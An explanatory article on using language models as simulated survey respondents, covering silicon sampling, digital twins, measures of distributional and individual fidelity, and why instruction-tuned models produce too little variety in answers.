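# How faithfully language-model agents reproduce the diversity of human societies, and what biases they bring to social simulation

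## How a language model is made to stand in for people

In social simulation with language models, researchers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of human subjects. A researcher tells the model to answer a questionnaire as a person of a certain age, sex and country, then repeats this with thousands of other descriptions and collects the answers in the form of a survey. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) lists the typical uses as estimating how opinions divide, probing the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit, and trying out a questionnaire before real people see it. Market researchers use the same method for products and advertisements. Others let many simulated people talk to one another and observe what the group does.

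Using a language model in place of people is attractive mostly because it is cheaper and faster. It is unclear whether one program, built to produce likely text, can reproduce how much people differ from each other, and whether its mistakes favour some people's views over others'. Both depend on the details of how the answers are produced.

### From the next word to an answer

Given some text, a language model calculates how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each "token", which may be a word or a piece of one). After "Can you come", the word "home" is much more probable than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more probable. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces a survey answer in the same way, by continuing a text that contains a description of a person and a question.

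How the program picks depends on a setting called temperature. In effect, it raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives "somewhat worried" a probability of 70% and "very worried" 30%. At a temperature of 1, repeated draws follow those odds. At 0.7 the odds become 77 to 23, and at 0 the program returns "somewhat worried" every time. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a test of simulated cultural tastes, used a temperature of 1 for all its models. Other researchers use 0, and some recent reasoning models do not let the user set the temperature. At 0, nearly all the variety in a simulated population has to come from differences between the descriptions.

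The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text, often trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and is not yet much use as an assistant. The developer then trains it further, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses and then on preferences. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to score outputs roughly as human raters would, and the developer adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The result is an instruction-tuned model, such as a public chatbot.

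Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, and fine-tuning then teaches it to produce text that raters like. Neither stage aims at a fair cross-section of public opinion. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that argues for using language models to simulate people, attributes the sameness of model output to these two objectives.

### One respondent from start to finish

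In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) filled a fixed template with the recorded traits of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. One prompt, which the paper prints in full, describes a 47-year-old woman in Poland who lives in a town or small city, has 14 years of education and a paid job, shares her household with two other people, is "coping on present income" and reports good health. Another 21 lines give her values on a scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", with equal treatment for everyone rated very much like her and being rich only a little like her.

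This description is the persona prompt, which specifies whom the model should answer as. It opens with an instruction to role-play "a consumer with these attributes", a phrase from market research, although the questions concern topics such as trust, politics and religion. The next part is the question, which in the example is how worried she is about climate change. The model must return one of five options, from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried", word for word. A short program then converts the reply into the survey's number for that option. Each question starts a new exchange with the same persona, and the model has no access to its earlier answers.

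In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each answered 15 questions as 14,000 different personas, producing 210,000 answers per model, almost all of them usable. Each persona represented a real person, which made it possible to compare each simulated answer with that person's actual answer, as well as the simulated population with the real one. A set of answers produced this way is called a silicon sample.

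Small details of the template can obscure facts about a person. One line of the Polish woman's persona reads "Ever had children living in household: Not applicable". In the survey file, that code means the interviewer skipped the question because children live with her now. The prompt does not explain this, as Suchecki and Florès acknowledge, so the line gives the model almost no information about a major fact of her life.

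Silicon sampling also assumes, though researchers seldom say so, that the model answers like a person picked at random from everyone who fits the profile. Many Polish women fit this description, and they do not all feel the same about climate change. If the assumption holds, a few thousand model answers should show about as much disagreement as a few thousand real ones. If the model instead gives the answer most typical of the profile, the averages may still look right while the disagreement disappears.

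There is no standard method. Kumagae and Kaneko give the model up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers with each new question, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. They shuffle the order of questions and traits because order can affect a model's answers. They generate 100 simulated respondents for every combination of traits, whereas Suchecki and Florès generate one for each real person. *Tastes without distinction* takes several model answers for each human respondent. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, calls persona prompting the dominant way to construct synthetic users, but two studies that use it may differ in nearly everything else.

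### Where the idea came from

The method and its name go back to 2022, when political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University published their experiments with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, started from an obvious objection. People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of anybody, so a model trained on their text should give a skewed picture of the public. Their answer was to take the mix of people from somewhere else:

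P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B

Here V is a vote and B is a backstory, a short first-person account of someone's traits. P(B), the share of each kind of person in the population, comes from a good human survey. The model supplies only P(V | B), the chance that a person with that backstory votes a certain way, so the skewed mix of internet users does not enter the sum. The model must still be right about each kind of person, which careful sampling cannot ensure.

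They called this requirement algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within many different human groups. They proposed four tests. Readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones, and should be able to infer the main traits in the backstory from the response. The response should follow naturally from the prompt, and the relationships between traits, opinions and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no numerical thresholds and instead asked for repeated evidence from different data and groups.

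Argyle and colleagues wrote that language models "do not contain just one bias, but *many*", and that the right prompt could select among them, whereas most discussion had treated bias as a single fault of the whole system. Given the backstory of a young, upper-class, white, strongly Republican man, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. When the backstory was that of an extremely liberal Hispanic Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. Neither description is fair, but partisans often do talk about the other side this way, and a model without such prejudice could not have reproduced it. Bias that follows demographic lines as it does among people is therefore useful for simulation.

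Their first study collected such four-word lists for 2,107 simulated people, each built from a real respondent, and hired 2,873 human judges. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly 60.1% of the time for human lists and 52.8% for GPT-3's, where chance would give 33%. Judges could therefore recognise political identity in the simulated lists, though less reliably than in the human ones.

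The second study was about presidential votes and used backstories from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. The researchers gave GPT-3 up to ten of each person's traits and measured how likely it was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. The last three columns below show how often the candidate GPT-3 rated more likely was the one the real person reported voting for.

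| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, ANES | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, strong partisans | Agreement, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

This was a striking result for 2022, especially because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the last of these elections. But the backstories included party identification and ideology, which largely predict how a strong Republican will vote. Among pure independents, for whom the prompt gives no such help, agreement in 2020 was little better than chance. The paper correctly notes that political scientists also find independents the hardest voters to predict, but it remains unclear how much the model adds when the persona doesn't already indicate the vote. The paper also considers its six-point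 error on Trump's 2020 share relatively small, though this amounts to twelve points on the gap between the two candidates.

A third study looked at more than voting. The researchers wrote up each person's 2016 ANES answers as an interview, left out one item, and had GPT-3 fill it in. They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association, to measure how strongly each pair of items was related. The average difference between the simulated and human values was −0.026. Pairs that were strongly related in the human data were mostly strongly related in GPT-3's output too, and the same was true of weakly related pairs.

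Argyle and colleagues said that none of this lets a model simulate a specific individual. They expected only distributions to match, and only with a large enough sample. They also limited their claim to US politics and one model.

### Digital twins and agents that interact

Later studies have tried to simulate specific individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines a digital twin as a language model combined with rich information about one person, so that it mimics that person's behaviour. The method is nearly the same as for a silicon sample, but instead of a list of traits, the prompt contains the person's answers to earlier questionnaires or, as in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the transcript of a two-hour interview. The researcher holds back some of the person's answers and checks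 whether the twin reproduces them.

An agent in a simulated society also needs ordinary computer code around the model, because its situation changes during the simulation. This code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, assembles each prompt, keeps records and passes on the model's output. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early example, a small virtual town with 25 inhabitants run on ChatGPT. The code kept a written log of each agent's experiences and retrieved the entries that were recent, important and relevant to the current situation. The model also condensed the log into general conclusions and drew up daily plans. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the invitation spread and several agents turned up.

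Social scientists simulated societies for decades before language models, using decision rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as one that moves a household when too few of its neighbours resemble it. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts how a language model takes the place of those rules in newer simulations, which researchers have used to study vaccine hesitancy and, in a society of more than 10,000 agents, a universal basic income. When two agents talk, the words of one become part of the other's prompt, so any error in how the model portrays a kind of person enters every conversation of an agent playing that kind of person.

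### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

Four surveys supply most of the real-world data used to judge simulated populations. The World Values Survey has interviewed representative national samples about values and beliefs since 1981, using a standardised questionnaire. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, it has reached over 120 countries, and its eighth wave runs from 2024 to 2026. The European Social Survey, from which the Polish persona comes, uses strict probability samples in each participating country, meaning that respondents are selected at random. The ANES covers American voting and party loyalty, and its 2024 wave has about 5,500 respondents.

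The fourth is the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys several times a year. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members sampled for a June 2026 survey responded, or 86%. The response rate falls to 3% once the calculation includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pollsters weight their data to make up for such losses, but the human benchmark is still an estimate.

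Two of these four surveys cover only the United States, which raises an older problem from psychology. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues pointed out that most subjects of behavioural research came from societies they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and that psychologists had been generalising about humanity from this unusual group. Much online text comes from the same societies, so a model may portray them better than others, and a researcher who tests it only on Americans will not notice.

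### Variety and direction

Faithfulness involves two separate questions, whether a simulation reproduces the variety among people and which way its errors lean. Suppose that among real women with the Polish persona's profile, half are somewhat worried about climate change, a quarter are one step less worried and a quarter are one step more worried. A simulation that answers "somewhat worried" every time gets the average exactly right but loses all the disagreement. If it instead moves every woman one step up the scale, the disagreement remains but the average is wrong.

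Anthis and colleagues call the first kind of failure a lack of diversity and the second bias, meaning systematic inaccuracy about particular groups. Reproducing prejudices that people really have is not bias in this sense. If English respondents hold a mistaken view of the French, accurately simulated respondents must hold it too. The two failures can occur together, and fixing one may cause the other. For example, a developer might make a neglected group appear more often but always as the same stereotype, which increases variety between groups but reduces it within that group.

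## What it means for a simulated population to be faithful

Most researchers who check simulated respondents against real ones compare only averages. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. Of these, 35 tested only the average answer to each question, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions.

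These tests measure different properties, and a simulation can have one without the others. Which properties matter depends on the simulation's purpose. A simulation used to estimate average support for a policy only has to get the average right. One used to study polarisation must also reproduce the right amount of disagreement, and a company that wants to predict one customer's answers needs a model that can distinguish that customer from others.

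### Averages and distributions

Aggregate fidelity is how closely simulated averages match human ones. The simplest measure is the error in points. GPT-3, for example, was off by six points on Trump's 2020 vote share. To compare questions with different scales, Park and colleagues divide the error by the standard deviation of the human answers (roughly, how far answers typically lie from their average). When they gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic traits, its averages on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, were off by 0.31 standard deviations.

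Other researchers report how strongly simulated averages correlate with real ones. Suchecki and Florès cite a test on the European Social Survey in which naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and actual country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But a constant error doesn't affect correlation, so simulated averages that were all exactly two points too high would still correlate perfectly with the real ones.

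Distributional fidelity concerns the share of people who choose each option. Let p and q be the human and simulated shares that choose a given option, and let P and Q be the shares that choose that option or a lower one. Three common measures are:

- Total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|, summed over the options
- Wasserstein distance = Σ |P − Q|, summed over the options
- SD ratio = simulated standard deviation ÷ human standard deviation

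Total variation is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, also counts how many steps along the scale those answers would have to move. An SD ratio (the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one) below 1 means the simulated people's answers vary less than real people's.

Suppose again that half the women who fit the Polish persona are somewhat worried about climate change, a quarter are one step less worried and a quarter one step more. Here is how three different simulations would score:

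| Simulated answers | Error in average | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is somewhat worried | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone is one step more worried than in reality | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Half are one step less worried, half one step more | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

All three are equally bad by total variation. The Wasserstein distance is larger for the upward shift, but only the SD ratio distinguishes complete agreement from a split into two camps.

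Researchers have not settled on one measure of faithfulness. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that gave survey questions to language models. Those that compared the results with human data used at least six different measures. Two popular ones, the squared error in averages and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), correlated at only 0.47 in Libovický's experiments, so a model that looks good on one may look mediocre on the other.

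In practice, simulated populations usually have too little spread. Ahn and colleagues found a median SD ratio of 0.63 for GPT-4.1, 0.58 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.49 for Socrates, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on social science experiments. GPT-3, the oldest model, was the exception at 0.99. GPT-4.1 and Socrates both ran at temperature 0, which itself limits variety.

A simulated population can match the human average and still vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. People favour 33, 50 and 66. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers but chose others far less often than people do. The paper also reviews 21 papers on simulated societies, 14 of which compared their results with human data. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked the variance, and most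 of those nine found less of it than among people.

### Spread within groups and between them

The total spread of simulated answers can also look about right when the differences between and within groups are wrong. Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 10. The real groups average 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. The simulated groups average 3 and 7, with a standard deviation of 1.0 within each group. The overall average is 5 in both cases.

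The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits neatly into two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages

In the real population, each group average lies one point from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 1² = 1. The variance within groups is 2.5² = 6.25. In the simulation, each group average lies two points from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 2² = 4. The variance within groups is 1² = 1.

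| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within groups | 6.25 | 1.00 |
| Variance between groups | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Total variance | 7.25 | 5.00 |
| Total standard deviation | 2.69 | 2.24 |
| Share of variance explained by group | 14% | 80% |

Members of the same group are much more alike in the simulation than in reality (flattening), and the gap between the groups is twice as large (exaggeration). These errors partly cancel in the total, so the SD ratio is 0.83, which would normally indicate only a mild loss of variety. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random member of the less favourable group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 29% of the time in reality, but only 0.2% of the time in the simulation.

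Language models can exaggerate how strongly people's politics predict their other opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models with real respondents. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

### Correlations between answers

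People's opinions on different issues tend to be related. For example, those who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. To test whether models reproduce such links, Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions in a set from the World Values Survey, first across real people and then across repeated runs of a model. The self-correlation distance summarizes the difference between the two sets of correlations as a single number. Between the populations of different countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

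Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, matched American averages about as closely as one Western country matches another. But its answers were too strongly correlated with each other, which put its self-correlation distance from Americans at 1.62, compared with 0.95 between Americans and Iranians. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, matched the averages less closely but had a smaller self-correlation distance of 1.29.

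Park and colleagues found the same excess in the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The average strength of correlation between pairs of General Social Survey questions was 0.12 among the participants and 0.36 among simulations of them built from demographic traits. A single underlying dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in the real answers and 43% in the simulated ones. Real people hold many combinations of views that fit no tidy pattern, and the simulations included too few of them.

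It is easy to build a generator that matches the distribution of answers to each question but not the correlations between questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees and drew each simulated answer separately from the real distribution for that question. This method scored 0.997 out of 1 for distributions but 0.011 for correlations, because each simulated employee was a random mixture of different people's answers.

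### Individual people

Individual fidelity applies when each simulated respondent represents a known person. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the two give the same answer, but it rewards flattening. In the Polish example, a model that always answers "somewhat worried" is right for half the women. A model that draws answers at random in the human proportions is right for only 37.5% of them on average (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²), because it reproduces the spread of answers but gives many of them to the wrong women. Park and colleagues likewise warn that accurate predictions for individuals do not guarantee a faithful population.

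Ahn and colleagues remove this advantage by subtracting the average human answer to each question from both the real and the simulated answers. This leaves each person's deviation, such as being one point more worried than average. They then compute the squared correlation between the real and simulated deviations, which is near 0 if the model cannot distinguish between people and 1 if the deviations correlate perfectly.

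When GPT-4.1 acted as digital twins of the participants in 18 studies, the result was 4.4%. Shuffling the simulated answers among the participants in each study leaves every average and distribution unchanged, but it reduced the result to at most 0.04%. The simulated answers therefore contained some real information about each person, but very little.

No model could reach 100% on this measure, because people do not repeat their answers exactly. In the Twin-2K-500 dataset, 2,058 participants answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable differences made up 61.2% of the variance in their deviations, and the rest was noise that no model could predict. The twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3% of the variance, or about an eleventh of what was predictable. The correlations in *Beyond the Mean* (2026) are also low. For respondents' ability to tell true information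 from misinformation, they ranged from 0.12 for the simplest of six methods to 0.37 for the best.

### Why a score needs a baseline and a ceiling

With demographic traits alone, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 60.4% of participants' answers in Park and colleagues' study. That number means little by itself. Random guessing would match 35%, and giving everyone the most common answer would match 59.3%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The demographic simulation therefore covered only about a twentieth of the distance between the most common answer and the human ceiling. (Interviews and earlier survey answers together raised its accuracy to 72.8%.)

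Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the ceiling, the highest accuracy achievable, which turns 60.4% into 76%. But always guessing the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale. Readers need this baseline to see whether the model predicts individuals better than a guess that ignores their differences, and they need the ceiling to see how much of its error was avoidable.

Ahn and colleagues applied a similar baseline to four datasets. It predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of the other participants' answers.

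| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Deviations explained by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 studies with digital twins | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES 2016, four attitude questions | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 experiments not used in training | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The baseline is more accurate than the models in every row, but unlike them, it uses human answers to the question it predicts. This makes it a good test of whether a model's predictions contain any information about individuals, but a researcher with a new question has no human answers to average.

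*When Synthetic Users Fail* used several baselines trained on a separate part of the human data, including a table of the most common answer for each demographic profile. On questions from the World Values Survey, all four language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested a cheaper alternative, which predicts answers from how similarly two questions are worded. Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small did not always beat it.

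A language model can predict average answers to new survey questions clearly better than a simple baseline, yet be worse at predicting how much people disagree. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a model to rank new survey questions from 2026 by their average answers. The model's ranking correlated at 0.71 with the real one, against 0.22 for a baseline that reused the answers to the most similarly worded question from 2025. When the questions were ranked by the variance of their answers, the baseline did better, at 0.43 to the model's 0.31, even though it was crude enough to match questions about travel to one about religious attendance.

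Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a stronger statistical baseline, the Gaussian copula. It learns the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions, then generates new respondents whose answers reproduce both. They compared it with 37 language models available in June 2026, using a combined score for distributions, correlations and three other statistical properties. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814 when simulating 100 employees. A copula fitted to the answers of 163 other employees scored 0.824, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886.

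That last figure is the ceiling, which is below 1 because the answers of 100 people never exactly match those of the full sample of 263. The best model's score of 0.814 is therefore closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, but the model does no better than a method that uses no language model. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights in the combined score. The model is clearly ahead, at 0.80 to 0.70, when differences between demographic groups and indirect effects between attitudes are given more weight.

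The baseline should also be tested on data it wasn't fitted to. When the copula was fitted to all 263 employees, it scored 0.936, higher than the real answers of the 100 people, but it was scored against the same data it had been fitted to.

### Coverage of whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko compare complete respondents rather than single answers or pairs of answers. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. On a rating scale, the difference is the gap between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. For options without an order, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they do not.

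Some people have unusual views and are far from everybody, including other real people. The respondent coverage gap (RCG) takes this into account:

RCG = D(real → simulated) ÷ D(real → other real)

Here D is the 95th percentile of nearest-neighbour distances. If 95% of real people have another real person within 0.20 and a simulated person within 0.25, the RCG is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. An RCG of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would.

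A companion measure, the off-support ratio (OSR), starts from the simulated people:

OSR = D(simulated → real) ÷ D(real → other real)

An OSR above 1 means that some simulated people are unusually far from any real person. If the RCG is above 1 and the OSR is below 1, the simulated people all resemble somebody real but cluster around typical profiles, which Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

They chose 100 questions at random from the US part of the World Values Survey (WVS), which had 2,594 respondents, and another 100 from the 2024 ANES, which had 5,453. They then formed groups of people who shared up to eight traits, 730 from the WVS and 603 from the ANES. For each group, they generated 100 simulated respondents and compared them with repeated random draws of 100 real members. This took 13.3 million queries per model. As a check, they replaced the simulated sample with a second sample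 of real people and got an RCG of 1.001 for the WVS and 1.000 for the ANES.

| Source of respondents | RCG, WVS | OSR, WVS | RCG, ANES | OSR, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 0.994 | 1.370 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 0.840 | 1.353 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 0.992 | 1.347 | 1.213 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 0.793 | 1.332 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.013 | 1.346 | 1.144 |
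| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 0.722 | 1.277 | 0.853 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |

All six models covered real people less well than independent draws, which pick each answer separately and so ignore how a person's views fit together. On both surveys, Gemini, Gemma and Llama produced people who clustered too closely around typical ones. On the ANES, the other three models also produced people unlike any real respondent.

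Much of the gap comes from people who are hard to cover. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the 95th percentile with the median, which describes more typical people, the language models outperformed independent draws in five of the twelve comparisons.

Older measures would not have shown the difference between independent draws and the copula. On the WVS, the two methods had almost the same distributional error, and independent draws scored 0.994 out of 1 on a published correlation measure. That measure compares how group averages vary together, so shuffling answers among the members of a group does not change the score.

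Part of the models' gap came from getting the distribution of answers to individual questions wrong. When the researchers adjusted the simulated answers so that each question matched the human distribution, the RCG fell to between 1.126 and 1.150 on the WVS and between 1.178 and 1.232 on the ANES. This was better than independent draws but still worse than the copula. Larger samples also lowered the RCG, but slowly. With 10,000 simulated people per group on a subset of the WVS groups, independent draws reached 1.003, while the three language models tested at that size remained between 1.09 and 1.13.

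The main tests used mostly small models with reasoning at its lowest setting, so Kumagae and Kaneko also tried more favourable conditions on a subset of the groups. Showing a model all of the simulated person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, lowered the RCG in all twelve combinations of model and survey. The RCG fell from 1.205 to 1.113 for Gemma on the WVS and from 1.274 to 1.156 for Llama on the ANES, both clearly better than independent draws.

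The larger GPT-5.4 scored 1.199 on the WVS and 1.262 on the ANES, where lower is better, compared with 1.270 and 1.390 for GPT-5.4-nano. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Flash-Lite on the ANES (1.250 against 1.356) but slightly worse on the WVS (1.238 against 1.218). On the ANES, both larger models scored slightly better than independent draws, which scored 1.266. Their simulated populations also contracted more than those of the smaller models, so the simulated people were more believable but also more typical. No setting beat the copula, which scored 1.040 on the WVS and 1.086 on the ANES for these groups.

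The comparison favours the statistical methods in that Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and scored them on the same groups of people, while the language models were given only demographic traits. They therefore repeated the test in the larger groups, fitting the baselines to 100 people and scoring them on 100 others. The copula's RCG on the WVS rose from 1.047 to 1.088, and that of independent draws rose by less than 0.01 on either survey. Every language model still did worse than every baseline, except that Llama tied with independent draws on the ANES. The baselines still needed 100 real people's answers to the same questions, and researchers who use silicon samples often have no such answers.

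## Why simulated respondents answer too much alike

Simulated people cluster around typical profiles partly because of how the model selects each answer. A chatbot asked the same question many times as the same persona usually gives the same answer every time, even when its settings allow randomness.

This is a problem because people's traits only partly determine their opinions. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, everything in the persona prompt together explains only 19% of the variance in real people's answers. The rest comes from facts the prompt leaves out and from chance, since people often answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Silicon sampling relies on the random draw of the model's answer to supply this remaining variation. But when Suchecki and Florès reran the same prompts, the variance between runs was only 12% of the unexplained variance in real people's answers.

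### Two hundred draws, one answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether a model can sample from a stated distribution when no personas are involved. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The percentages only determined which single answer the model gave. When they asked for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o answered 1 every time.

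GPT-4o's answers also varied too little when it was asked to be random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When it could not choose 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

Tests with real survey questions gave much the same result. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew's American Trends Panel and wrote 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party. They then put each of 20 questions to five personas, 50 times per persona. The answer was the same in all 50 repeats for 57% of these 100 persona-question pairs, and the same more than nine times in ten for 80% of them.

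The personas did not differ enough from one another for the simulated population to reflect the real one. With one answer from each of the 100 personas, the average total variation distance from the Pew results was 0.46, so nearly half the simulated answers would have to change to match them. Giving the personas the traits of people who had actually answered each question did not help (0.48).

### Why a higher temperature does not help

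The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, which evens out the odds. To see why this fails, it helps to look at the scores, called logits, that the model calculates for each option before turning them into probabilities. For two options, only the gap between the scores matters:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = e^(gap ÷ T)

At a temperature of 1, a model splits its answers 70/30 between two options when their log-probabilities differ by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a difference of more than 14 for GPT-4o when it was instructed to produce that split. Without the instruction, the difference was 6.5, so the instruction moved the model further from the requested split.

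A gap of 14 makes A about 1.2 million times as likely as B. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, A is still about 1,100 times as likely. Restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5, but temperature acts on every word in the model's vocabulary, so the output would be gibberish. The gap also differs between questions, so no single temperature would suit them all. On 13 of the Pew questions, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the distance from the real results by only 0.016.

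### Describing the answers instead

Another possible remedy is to give the model a procedure for choosing an answer at random. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it fell below 0.70. Over 200 attempts, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. None of the eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time worked well, with the average distance from the target distribution between 0.43 and 0.52.

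It fell to 0.03 when GPT-4o stated the probability of each option and ordinary software sampled from those probabilities. Asking for a list of 20 answers worked equally well, but the answers were not independent draws. They came in nearly the same order each time, and lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The original failure returned when the list had only one answer.

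Asking a model to describe the distribution of answers directly also works for public opinion. GPT-4o was asked once per question how the US public would divide, with no personas. Its average error against the Pew results was 0.22, less than half that of the simulated respondents. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its error was 0.34, against 0.49 for the simulated respondents. Three small open models were also more accurate when describing the distribution than when simulating respondents. However, Pew publishes its results, so the models may partly be recalling them, and Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check a description's accuracy in advance for a new population without human data.

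A description of the public's answers to each question also doesn't show which answers the same person would give. Suppose a model correctly states that half the public supports a tax and half supports a new road. The same people might support both, or nobody might. Drawing each answer separately would ignore any link between the two opinions. Asking the model for the probability of every combination of answers becomes impossible as questions are added, since 100 questions with five options each have about 10^70 combinations. A simulated society needs separate agents, each of whom gives one answer to each question and then behaves consistently with it.

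*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, offers a partial workaround, which is to ask for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. On the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found this method about as accurate as their own descriptions (0.23 against 0.22). *Verbalized Sampling* also tests it on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a charity. At each turn, the model playing the potential donor proposed several replies, and a program picked one and added it to the conversation, so the next reply could depend on what that donor had already said. With this method, GPT-4.1 reproduced the pattern of real donations about as well as a smaller model trained on real conversations of this kind, although its language remained more complex than people's. The same procedure could work for a questionnaire, though each answer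 would cost more. However, the donation test doesn't show whether one respondent's views on many subjects would fit together.

### Shuffling the question

Where each persona has to give its own answer, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt. Their method, Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, picks at random from four orders of the answer options, three ways of phrasing the question and three positions for the persona text. It changes neither the persona nor the number of model calls. This reduced the distance to the Pew results by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller test, changing only the order or only the phrasing gave over half the benefit, while changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words did little.

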